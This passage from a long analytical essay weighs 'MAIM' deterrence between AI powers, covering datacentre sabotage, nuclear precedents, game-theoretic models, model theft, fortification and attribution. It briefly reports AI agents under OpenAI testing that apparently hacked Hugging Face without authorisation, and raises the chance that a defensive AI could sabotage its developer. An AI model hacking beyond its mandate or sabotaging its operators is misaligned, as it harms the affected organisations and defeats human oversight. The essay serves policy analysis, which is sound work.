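A large AI training run would be harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs many thousands of closely linked chips. A developer with only one suitable site might have to wait for it to be rebuilt, but one with several could load a saved copy of the model at another site and continue, displacing that site's other work. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that Amazon could easily cope with losing one datacentre, but that losing several in the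 same zone could leave too little capacity. An attacker trying to stop an AI developer would likewise have to disable most of the sites large enough for the run and keep them disabled.

### What happened to sabotaged nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in about 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI says that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) similarly estimates that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. However, only about half of the installed machines were enriching uranium at the time, so Iran may have lost a larger share of its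 working capacity.

Estimates of the delay vary more. In 2012, David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration's internal estimates put it at 18 months to two years, though some experts were sceptical. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argued that the evidence of serious damage was circumstantial and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period. Both could be partly right, since a programme can grow and still be well behind where it would have been. Natanz was also a convenient target because it had thousands of similar machines in one place, whereas a country's AI chips are likely to be more varied and spread out.

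Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was more complete. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, near Baghdad, before it had started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme was badly run and had to take a slower, more difficult technical route, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. A government that lost its largest datacentre might similarly move its work to smaller sites, which are harder to find (section 4).

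In June 2025, first Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors had lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade.

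Like enriched uranium, a saved AI model preserves most of the work already done and is easy to move. Its owner can also copy it, so bombing the data center would not destroy the model if a copy were stored elsewhere.

These cases also differ from MAIM in two important ways. Iraq and Iran were much weaker than their attackers, while the United States and China could each hit back at the other's AI industry. A delay may also matter more in AI, because two years is a modest setback for a nuclear programme that takes decades but could leave an AI leader far behind.

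### How delays add up

Suppose, as an invented example, that the leading country needs 12 more months of work to build a superintelligence and its rival needs 18. Each attacks the other every four months, and each attack has a 60 per cent chance of setting the victim back by three months. On average, each country loses 1.8 months of work out of every four. That leaves 2.2 months of progress, or 55 per cent of the normal pace, so the leader takes about 22 months to finish and the rival about 33.

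Sabotage has slowed both countries but increased the leader's margin from six months to 11, which works against a strategy meant to prevent any state from getting far ahead. If only the leader is attacked, it still takes 22 months, but the rival finishes first, after 18. Each government therefore has a strong incentive to become the better saboteur, and the weaker saboteur has the most to fear if they attack each other.

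These are averages, and a government might hope to do better. There is a 16 per cent chance that the attacks in months four and eight would both fail, letting the leader finish on schedule. Even if the attacks succeeded, the leader would eventually finish. A government that wanted superintelligence badly enough might go ahead despite the risk of delay.

To halt a project, attacks have to destroy work about as fast as the developer can do it. If the attacks came every two months instead of every four, with the same odds and the same damage, the leader would lose an average of 1.8 months of work out of every two. It would progress at a tenth of its normal pace, so 12 months of work would take ten years. Doubling the number of attacks can therefore turn a delay into something close to a halt, so the line between the two is not as sharp as MIRI's objection might suggest.

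Keeping up such a campaign would be hard. Defenders usually fix the weakness that an attack reveals, so later attacks might succeed less often. However, repairs could also take longer as spare parts ran out. Timing matters even more if the project is already running an intelligence recursion. If research were going ten times faster, as in the example in section 3, the developer might finish before the second attack.

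The invented example resembles what MIRI has seen in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Participants playing the United States and China have commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. According to MIRI's essay, espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game encountered so far. MIRI admits that this is "obviously a limited sample". The results also depend on how much damage the organisers decide an attack should do, which is itself disputed, so the games are better evidence about what players choose to do than about whether sabotage works.

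A delay may be too small a penalty to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues, who argue that halting one's own AI development is about as bad as suffering a maiming attack, because either way the country loses its programme. A state that expects sabotage might as well try to build superintelligence. This argument leaves out the money that a failed attempt would waste and the danger that the conflict would spread. But if sabotage merely turns 12 months of work into 22, trying is even more attractive, because the country eventually gets its superintelligence.

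Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has to hold only for some years (section 2). The ten extra months in the example fall short of that, but they could still be valuable if governments used them to negotiate inspections or work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, too, think the main benefit of deterrence is that it might delay the most advanced systems, which would give researchers longer to develop better methods for keeping AI under control.

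### Why theft may count as sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists stealing a rival's model under covert sabotage on its example escalation ladder, together with secretly degrading the rival's training runs. This seems odd at first, because theft leaves the owner with a working model that it can keep improving.

The owner loses exclusive possession, which matters a great deal if it was hoping for a strategic monopoly. This is also the only loss considered so far that the owner cannot repair. It can restart a training run or rebuild a datacentre, but it cannot make a rival give back every copy of a file. In the example above, equal sabotage increased the leader's margin to 11 months. If the rival instead stole the leader's latest model and could use it just as well, the margin would fall from six months to roughly nothing, at least until the leader improved its model again. A rival with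 fewer chips would gain less (section 3).

Theft, however, doesn't slow AI development as a whole. After a theft, two countries have a model close to superintelligence instead of one, and either might lose control of the model it builds next. A government that mainly fears domination should therefore favour theft much more than one that mainly fears loss of control. Developers are also supposed to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models (section 2), and a company whose security is weak enough for Beijing to be confident of stealing its models might not keep out a well-organised criminal group.

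The possibility of theft may even make war less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rival projects or stealing their rivals' best models. A leading country that made its models impossible to steal would remove one of the less violent options.

### Could a developer fortify its datacentres?

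Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles, so the obvious protection is to build underground. They think construction could take three to five times as long as usual, or six to ten years for a datacentre that would normally take two. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, which would leave less money for chips. Cooling a giant computer underground is also difficult, and there might be no room to expand if its owner later needed ten times as many chips.

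An underground project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival would have years to sabotage its construction. The rival could also threaten something else the owner values. Israel had no bombs powerful enough to reach Iran's buried facility at Fordow, but the United States did, and used them.

The cost alone might not deter a superpower. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, the UAE's Stargate project will spend $30 billion on its first gigawatt of computing capacity. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost $150 billion above ground, so several hundred billion for a protected site is a large but conceivable premium. The years of delay are the stronger part of the argument, because no country can accept them if it believes its rivals are only months behind.

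The argument also depends on a project needing one enormous site. If training methods improve enough (section 4), a developer could scatter its chips among ordinary buildings. Each building would be easy to destroy, but an attacker would need to find and hit many of them. If the developer split its chips equally among 20 sites, it would still have three-quarters of them after an attacker destroyed five. Until training methods improve that much, however, spreading the chips out probably makes them less useful for the largest training runs.

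The UAE seems to be considering several kinds of protection at once. It had planned a single ten-square-mile, five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that six people familiar with the project told Reuters the war had prompted a rethink. NDTV Profit's account of the same report says the project will now probably become a network of datacentres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. They may also put sites that handle highly sensitive data underground or inside mountains. Limiting burial to the most sensitive sites would be consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that burying everything would cost too much.

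In April, Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE could be a target and released a video that they claimed showed its location. The UAE responded with plans to protect the project and kept building it. The developer, G42, says work is going as planned and expects the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the 20 per cent of the campus it was expected to occupy.

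This case does not show that MAIM fails. Iran was attacking countries that hosted American forces, and did not offer to spare the UAE's datacentres if the UAE gave up advanced AI, so the Emiratis had no reason to think that restraint would make them safer. But the case does suggest that when a government values a project highly, attacks on its datacentres may lead it to spread them out and defend them, which makes the next attack harder.

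### Would the leader's own AI protect it?

A developer's AI can help more with security as it improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an advanced project could use so many AIs to find and fix faults in its software that even a determined government would struggle to break in. AI-assisted surveillance might also catch disloyal employees. Cyberattacks may already be less reliable than MAIM requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing work by Max Smeets, observe that few cyberattacks have had a major impact, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces, and that severely damaging a chosen target seems hard.

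*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measuring deterrence by the number of critical software flaws, unknown to the defender, that could cripple a major AI project. If AIs find and repair those flaws faster than a rival can discover them, the number falls and the deterrent weakens. The leader in AI would have the best AI for this work and full access to its own systems, whereas an attacker has to study them from outside.

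Attackers can use AI too. A model that finds software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's Mythos can (section 3), helps people exploit them as well as repair them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure, which would include the power plants that datacentres depend on. An AI developer may have no authority to repair a power company's systems.

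Relying on AI for protection also carries the risk that the AI itself will commit sabotage. It would need wide access to the developer's network, and in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues considered the safeguards on AI systems only partly reliable.

AI defenders have other limits. They can repair software quickly, but somebody may have to replace old equipment in a power station by hand. They cannot fully rule out that a trusted employee means harm, and secure software cannot stop a missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the balance between attack and defence in AI-assisted hacking as unknown.

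If defence does win, rivals may still not be safe from each other. If a project became almost impossible to hack, they would have to either accept it or attack it physically, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a deterrent resting solely on missiles would be dangerously unstable, and that one important rival without good hackers would be enough to create the problem.

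## Would the threat be believed, and could acting on it start a war?

Under MAIM, one government decides whether to start a project that its rival would see as a bid for dominance, and the rival decides whether to attack the project. The first government will hold back only if it expects an attack that would make the project not worth starting. It will expect such an attack only if attacking would make sense for the rival once the project was under way. Two simple inequalities show how hard it is to meet both conditions at once. The numbers in them are invented and serve only to show how the results change as the inputs change.

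### When racing is worth the risk

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage defeats the project, *G* the gain from finishing it, and *L* the investment lost if it fails. *P* is the further punishment the government expects for trying, meaning the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The government goes ahead when

(1 − *s*)*G* > *sL* + *P*

Sabotage deters only if its probability of success, *s*, is at least (*G* − *P*) / (*G* + *L*). If a superintelligence would be worth 1,000 units (*G*), a failed project would waste 50 (*L*), and the government expects no punishment (*P* = 0), sabotage has to succeed about 95 per cent of the time. An expected punishment of 300 units lowers that to about 67 per cent.

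The figure of 1,000 assumes that the government would stay in control of what it built. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of losing control, and would lose 1,000 units if that happened, finishing the project is worth 600 minus 400, or 200 units. Sabotage without punishment then deters at 80 per cent. If the government thought the odds of losing control were even, the project would be worth nothing and nobody would need to threaten it. The developer's temptation therefore depends heavily on how likely it thinks loss of control is, while a rival has much the same reason to attack whatever it believes about that risk (section 2). *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reports a similar effect in its game models, where adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the race can create conditions for cooperation.

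Even 80 per cent is hard to reach, since sabotage may only delay a project (section 5). MIRI notes that cautious leaders might hold back at lower odds than a calculation like this suggests (section 8).

### When sabotage is worth the risk

The rival attacks when

*sH* > *wW*

where *H* is the harm it expects from the finished project, *w* is the chance that attacking leads to war, and *W* is the cost of that war. Let *H* be 500 and *W* 2,000. A missile strike that has an 80 per cent chance of defeating the project and a 30 per cent chance of starting a war averts 400 units of expected harm at an expected cost of 600, so the rival leaves its missiles where they are. A cyberattack with a 40 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of war averts 200 at a cost of 100, so the rival goes ahead.

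The developer can do the same sums. It doesn't believe the threat of a missile strike, which would stop the project, so it expects only a cyberattack. That has a 40 per cent chance of success, far below the 95 per cent needed to deter an eager government or the 80 per cent needed to deter a cautious one, so the developer builds.

Repeated attacks could narrow the gap. If the attempts were independent, three such cyberattacks would have a 78 per cent chance of defeating the project, just short of what would deter the cautious developer. The rival would keep trying as long as each attempt carried less than a 10 per cent risk of war. But the victim would be repairing its defences between attacks, and it might not tolerate a third even if it had tolerated the first two.

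### From denial to punishment

A rival that cannot make failure likely enough to deter a developer can also threaten punishment. If the chance of sabotage were 40 per cent, the eager developer would hold back only if it expected 580 units of punishment, and the cautious one only if it expected 100. These figures are the threatened harm multiplied by the chance that the rival follows through. If the developer put that chance at one in five, the rival would have to threaten 2,900 units of harm to deter the eager developer, which is more than the total harm from a war in this example, or 500 to deter the cautious one.

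MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the calculation. Because it doubts that delay alone would deter (section 5), it thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks on targets unrelated to AI, or on general hostilities. That would turn a fairly stable form of deterrence into a much more dangerous one. Larger punishments would also do more harm to the rival inflicting them, and the developer could more easily dismiss the threat as a bluff.

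An escalation ladder may make the threat more believable. MIRI grants that a rival could show it was willing to act by starting with mild attacks and escalating until the developer took it seriously. That seems right, but each step would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the standoff is supposed to make attacks unnecessary.

How strong a threat MAIM needs depends mostly on how much the developer fears its own project. Two governments that both thought they might lose control of a superintelligence could deter each other with moderately good sabotage and modest punishments, but if both were confident of staying in control, they would need threats on the scale of war. MAIM therefore works best between governments that already have their own good reasons to hold back.

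### Can the saboteur be deterred?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that the victim can threaten the attacker in turn. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. As evidence, Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which they say the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

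The key passage is less explicit. In the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the review reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The passage doesn't mention cyberattacks, but it clearly could cover them, because hackers could seriously harm any of those targets.

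Sources disagree about whether the wording was new. The NTI commentary calls the added sentences unprecedented. The US Department of Defense (now the Department of War) presented them as clarifying long-standing policy. Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reports that Robert Soofer and Greg Weaver, two of the review's main authors, told reporters the language did not differ from the Obama administration's.

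The threshold is high on either reading. An attack that blacked out several American cities to stop one datacentre could well meet it, but a training run that produced a disappointing model for unexplained reasons could not. The policy therefore gives China a strong reason to avoid the most severe attacks on the escalation ladder, but very little reason to avoid the mildest.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, reaches a similar view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody, including the government that would have to respond, can say in advance where the threshold lies. Threatening to hit the attacker's AI industry in return may not work either, because a state that is losing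 the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. To protect its project, the leader has to threaten something worse than the attack it suffered, and rivals would have reason to doubt that it would follow through.

A leader could try to solve that problem by committing itself to massive retaliation. One reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article called this "effective hardening", because it would protect a datacentre as well as concrete does. The reader thought it plausible but destabilising. Mueller mentions another method, which is to put vulnerable assets near civilians so that an attack on them looks more likely to escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends the reverse, building datacentres in remote places (section 2). This would lower *w*, the chance that an attack leads to war,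 and so make the threat of sabotage more believable and less dangerous. A government that wanted to escape MAIM might therefore prefer to build near civilians.

Public attitudes also affect *w*. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a datacentre as unacceptable. MAIM depends on nearly the opposite view. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt to strategic reality, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence.

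Existing law offers less support for MAIM attacks. Mueller distinguishes a preemptive attack, launched just before an enemy's own expected attack, from a preventive one, launched because a state would rather fight now than later. Preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption, but a government that bombs a datacentre because of what the finished AI might do in two years is attacking preventively. Norms could still change, as they did with nuclear weapons. Until they do, an attacker has to plan for a victim that believes it has been wronged.

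The threat is already credible at the bottom of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their computer systems even when little is at stake. Few governments would doubt that such an agency would interfere with a project it feared, but it is uncertain whether anyone would order the attacks that could stop the project.

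### RAND's warning about a hair trigger

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a March 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that living under such threats would itself be dangerous. They think the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that any government's intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

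The point about targets is strong against a plan to wreck a whole industry, but weaker against a plan to interrupt one intelligence recursion at a few large sites, particularly by cyberattack. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly have the smaller task in mind. Even then, the point becomes somewhat stronger if the developer can move the work elsewhere.

A developer that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked might be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr says this would give the developer a veto over its rival's strategy. The rival would also have to act before the developer reached superintelligence, without knowing when that would be. Each government would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the commentary warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

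Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to do so without facing retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is about preemption, but they don't accept that this makes the theory unsound.

The paper could be defended better than it is in its own text. In the nuclear case, striking first is an advantage because it destroys the weapons the victim would have fired back. Sabotaging a datacentre leaves the victim's hackers and missiles untouched. The reader who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article made much the same point. A state that expects sabotage therefore cannot protect its own project by sabotaging first, and Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack (section 1) should be weaker here than between two vulnerable nuclear forces.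 This defence does not address the hidden deadline, which is a separate cause of haste.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to RAND's charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive" by saying that these words better describe a bid for dominance. This may settle who deserves the blame, but the chance of war depends on what each government believes, and each can believe that the other started it. Their stronger reply is that any race to superintelligence would frighten governments (section 4). The RAND commentary shows that a world of MAIM threats would be dangerous. To show that MAIM makes things worse, it would also have to show that frightened governments would attack less often without an agreed escalation ladder.

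In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests a less alarming way to use force. A coalition of states would threaten action against anyone who breached defined safety and security standards, including military action in extreme cases. He thinks a graded set of responses with a clear trigger for each would make enforcement more credible. Any military strike would be the same as under MAIM, but the target would know which rule it had broken and could have avoided breaking it. Governments would first have to agree on the standards.

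### Does MAIM have a stable equilibrium?

The day after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, a critic posted a more sweeping objection online, arguing that MAIM cannot be stable even in theory. The argument uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side gains by launching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. In the critic's version of the AI case, each government can choose controlled development, race for superintelligence, or attack the rival's project. Because winning the race may bring an unlimited payoff, which the critic writes as infinity, racing always beats controlled development, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

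This argument depends on giving the prize infinite value. Any chance of an infinite prize outweighs any finite punishment, so no threat could deter someone from pursuing it. By the same reasoning, no threat could have deterred a leader in 1962 who placed infinite value on conquering Europe. The critic's table also treats attacking as one option alongside a government's others, whereas under MAIM a government attacks in response to racing.

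If the prize is finite and a rival attacks only in response to racing, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. The cautious government from earlier gains 200 units if it finishes and loses 50 if it fails. If sabotage succeeds 85 per cent of the time and there is no further punishment, racing has an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 42.5, so the government does better to hold back as long as its rival does. The rival must also be willing to carry out the attack, or the threat is empty. With the earlier values for *H* and *W*, it is willing if the attack has less than about a 21 per cent chance of starting a war.

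Mutual racing can also be an equilibrium. A government has more to gain from its own superintelligence when its rival is racing, because the system would also protect it from domination. If that raises the value of finishing from 200 units to 500, racing brings an expected gain of 75 against the same loss of 42.5, and both governments race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a rabbit alone, and each does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Kluth hopes that the United States and China can come to see AI as a stag hunt, with its benefits as the stag, but he thinks the present contest looks more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve.

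The objection therefore fails as a proof, but it does show that restraint is stable only for some values of *s*, *G* and *w*, and that it can break down if either government comes to expect a race. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful, since states can improve their ability both to see a rival's project and to sabotage it. Better sabotage does raise *s*, but it also gives each government more to fear from the other, and a developer that fears sabotage will spend more on hiding its project.

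### Why states start preventive wars

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, set out the standard account of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that they sometimes fail to reach one because a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the settlement later.

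Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100 units. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 per cent chance once its rival has grown stronger, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War today is therworth 60 to the declining state and 20 to the rising state, so both would do better if the rising state offered 65 and kept 35. Later, war will be worth only 10 to the declining state, and the rising state can cut the declining state's share to little more than that. If the declining state cares mainly about the long run, it attacks now, although both sides would have preferred the original deal if anyone could have enforced it.

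A superintelligence could produce a very large shift of this kind, which is why American promises to use one peacefully would not reassure Russia or China. The theory also offers some support for MAIM, because the declining state has no reason to fight if sabotage, or an inspected agreement not to build, prevents the shift. But a country that developed advanced AI first may also be tempted to attack the runner-up to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as to deny them to others.

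Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be large, for much the same reasons as the nuclear specialists in section 3. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. Better AI would make a state stronger, but the outcome would still depend on how much of that risk each side was willing to run. He concludes that the fear of coming second justifies neither panic nor preemptive attack.

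Fearon also warns against assuming that AI could do anything physics allows. Anyone who reasons that way will find threats that have no defence, and will conclude that the only rational policy is to destroy all such research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Some of the case for sabotage is open to this criticism because it relies on inventions that nobody can foresee. But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. His argument is about domination, so a government that feared a rival would lose control of its AI could accept the whole argument and still want the rival's project stopped.

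Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. They may also see alternatives to attacking. China might let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy the results, and rely on putting them to use faster. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control a superintelligence built by a private American company. Mueller notes that wars between states are rare even though hostility is common. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

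The American debate over China's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1964 is a useful precedent, because the United States was far stronger than China and still chose not to attack. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger, and officials studied options that included air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the programme or tolerate American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

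Others in Washington were less worried than Kennedy. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, because the United States would remain overwhelmingly superior. He also argued that an attack might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, would probably only delay China's program, and would do serious political damage. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

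In terms of the second inequality, American officials thought that *s* was doubtful, that *H* was bearable and that war with China, perhaps drawing in the Soviet Union, would be too damaging. Hendrycks and his co-authors would say that *H* is far larger for a superintelligence than for a few crude bombs, and if leaders agree, the precedent is much weaker. But war would also be more damaging now, because China can strike American cities, which it could not do in 1964.

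### Who did it?

A victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. Mueller thinks nobody could bomb American datacentres anonymously, but quieter attacks may be harder to trace, and a government confident of staying hidden is hard to deter with threats. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because an AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and an autonomous swarm of AIs might have no clear operator.

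Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out (section 2). That is true of the developer's decision to race, but it doesn't help a government that has just lost a datacentre and is choosing whom to punish. The reply is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion that a state can use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, because the warning is of little use if the rival can't tell who sent it or mistakes it for an equipment fault.

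AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could also launch an attack without their developer knowing. In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers to download, was hacked. It disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that the intruders were probably agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing.

No government ordered the attack. A government could mistake such an event for sabotage by another state, though this is an inference. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have seen an attack from an American company's systems. American officials would have denied involvement in good faith, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe them.

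A victim can also take months to learn of an intrusion. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 of a June intrusion into an online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If a government discovered a similar intrusion at an AI laboratory three months late, it would have to work out who was responsible from whatever records remained, and it might already have attacked or accused somebody else. A real saboteur could also make its work look like that of runaway agents. This would lower the risk of retaliation and make covert sabotage more tempting, but the victim would not learn what its rival was prepared to do.

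## Do governments behave as though this deterrence already exists?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers. They could mean that governments already have the means and the motive to sabotage one another's AI projects. The reader who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article took it roughly that way, and pointed out that states could severely disrupt any of today's large projects. Or they could mean that governments are already holding one another back. Only that would be deterrence, and it should be visible in what governments say and do:

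1. A government that fears a rival's project tells the rival, in public or through diplomats, what it won't tolerate and what it might do.
2. The country in the lead avoids the riskiest research, at least partly because it expects sabotage.
3. Governments put large datacentres far from cities and don't fortify them against other states.
4. Rivals negotiate over inspections.

The absence of attacks doesn't show whether deterrence exists, because there would be none if deterrence worked perfectly and none if no government had ever thought about it. The leading state's behaviour is more informative. If that state continues towards the forbidden research, nobody is deterring it yet.

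### What Washington has done

In November 2024, a few months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission used that term for AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it had something close to superintelligence in mind. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would sabotage such a project (section 2). The commission proposed one in a public report, which suggests that American officials did not take that danger for granted.

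A year later, President Trump launched a project with a similar label but a different purpose. His November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data to train AI for research. A foreign government would not necessarily see that as a bid for superintelligence, but the White House evidently did not expect the comparison to provoke an attack.

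The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, and most of it concerns ordinary competition, such as building datacentres faster and selling American AI abroad. Parts of it fit *Superintelligence Strategy*. It calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, the bottom rung of the escalation ladder, and suggests using location checks to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands. But the plan also moves away from mutual vulnerability by calling for datacentres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, although these are for military and intelligence work and not necessarily for training the largest models. The United Arab Emirates has gone further in this direction since Iran's attacks, with plans to spread out and defend its largest AI project (section 5).

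Export controls are the closest the United States has come to openly trying to slow China's AI. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules many times. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through datacentres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

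These controls may well deny China computing power, but they don't work as a deterrent threat. A deterrent threat is conditional, so the rival can avoid the harm by holding back. China faces the controls whether or not it is close to an intelligence recursion, so it has nothing to gain from restraint. The controls also come from the leader and are meant to keep it ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Under MAIM, a large lead provokes sabotage, so a government that feared sabotage would be wary of announcing that it wanted a large lead.

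The US government doesn't treat the chips as though they will decide who dominates the world, either. Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict other Nvidia chips. They seem to be arguing about how hard to press a commercial and military competitor.

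President Trump has also shown little interest in holding back. When he agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to set up an AI alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). American companies have been just as open. Hendrycks and Khoja want to make an intelligence recursion a red line, but they report that most leading AI companies are planning for one, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what it would mean to do a decade's research in a year or a month. If the companies believed that China would respond by attacking their datacentres, they would have good reason to be more discreet.

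OpenAI did shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (section 4), but it acted on the results of its own safety tests. Delaney points out that if the United States gave in to Chinese threats, it might claim to be slowing down for safety reasons, because that would be less humiliating. Outsiders therefore can't take the stated reason for restraint entirely at face value. In this case, though, a company made the decision while the president was arguing against more guardrails, which would be a strange way for a government to hide a concession.

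### What Chinese officials say they fear

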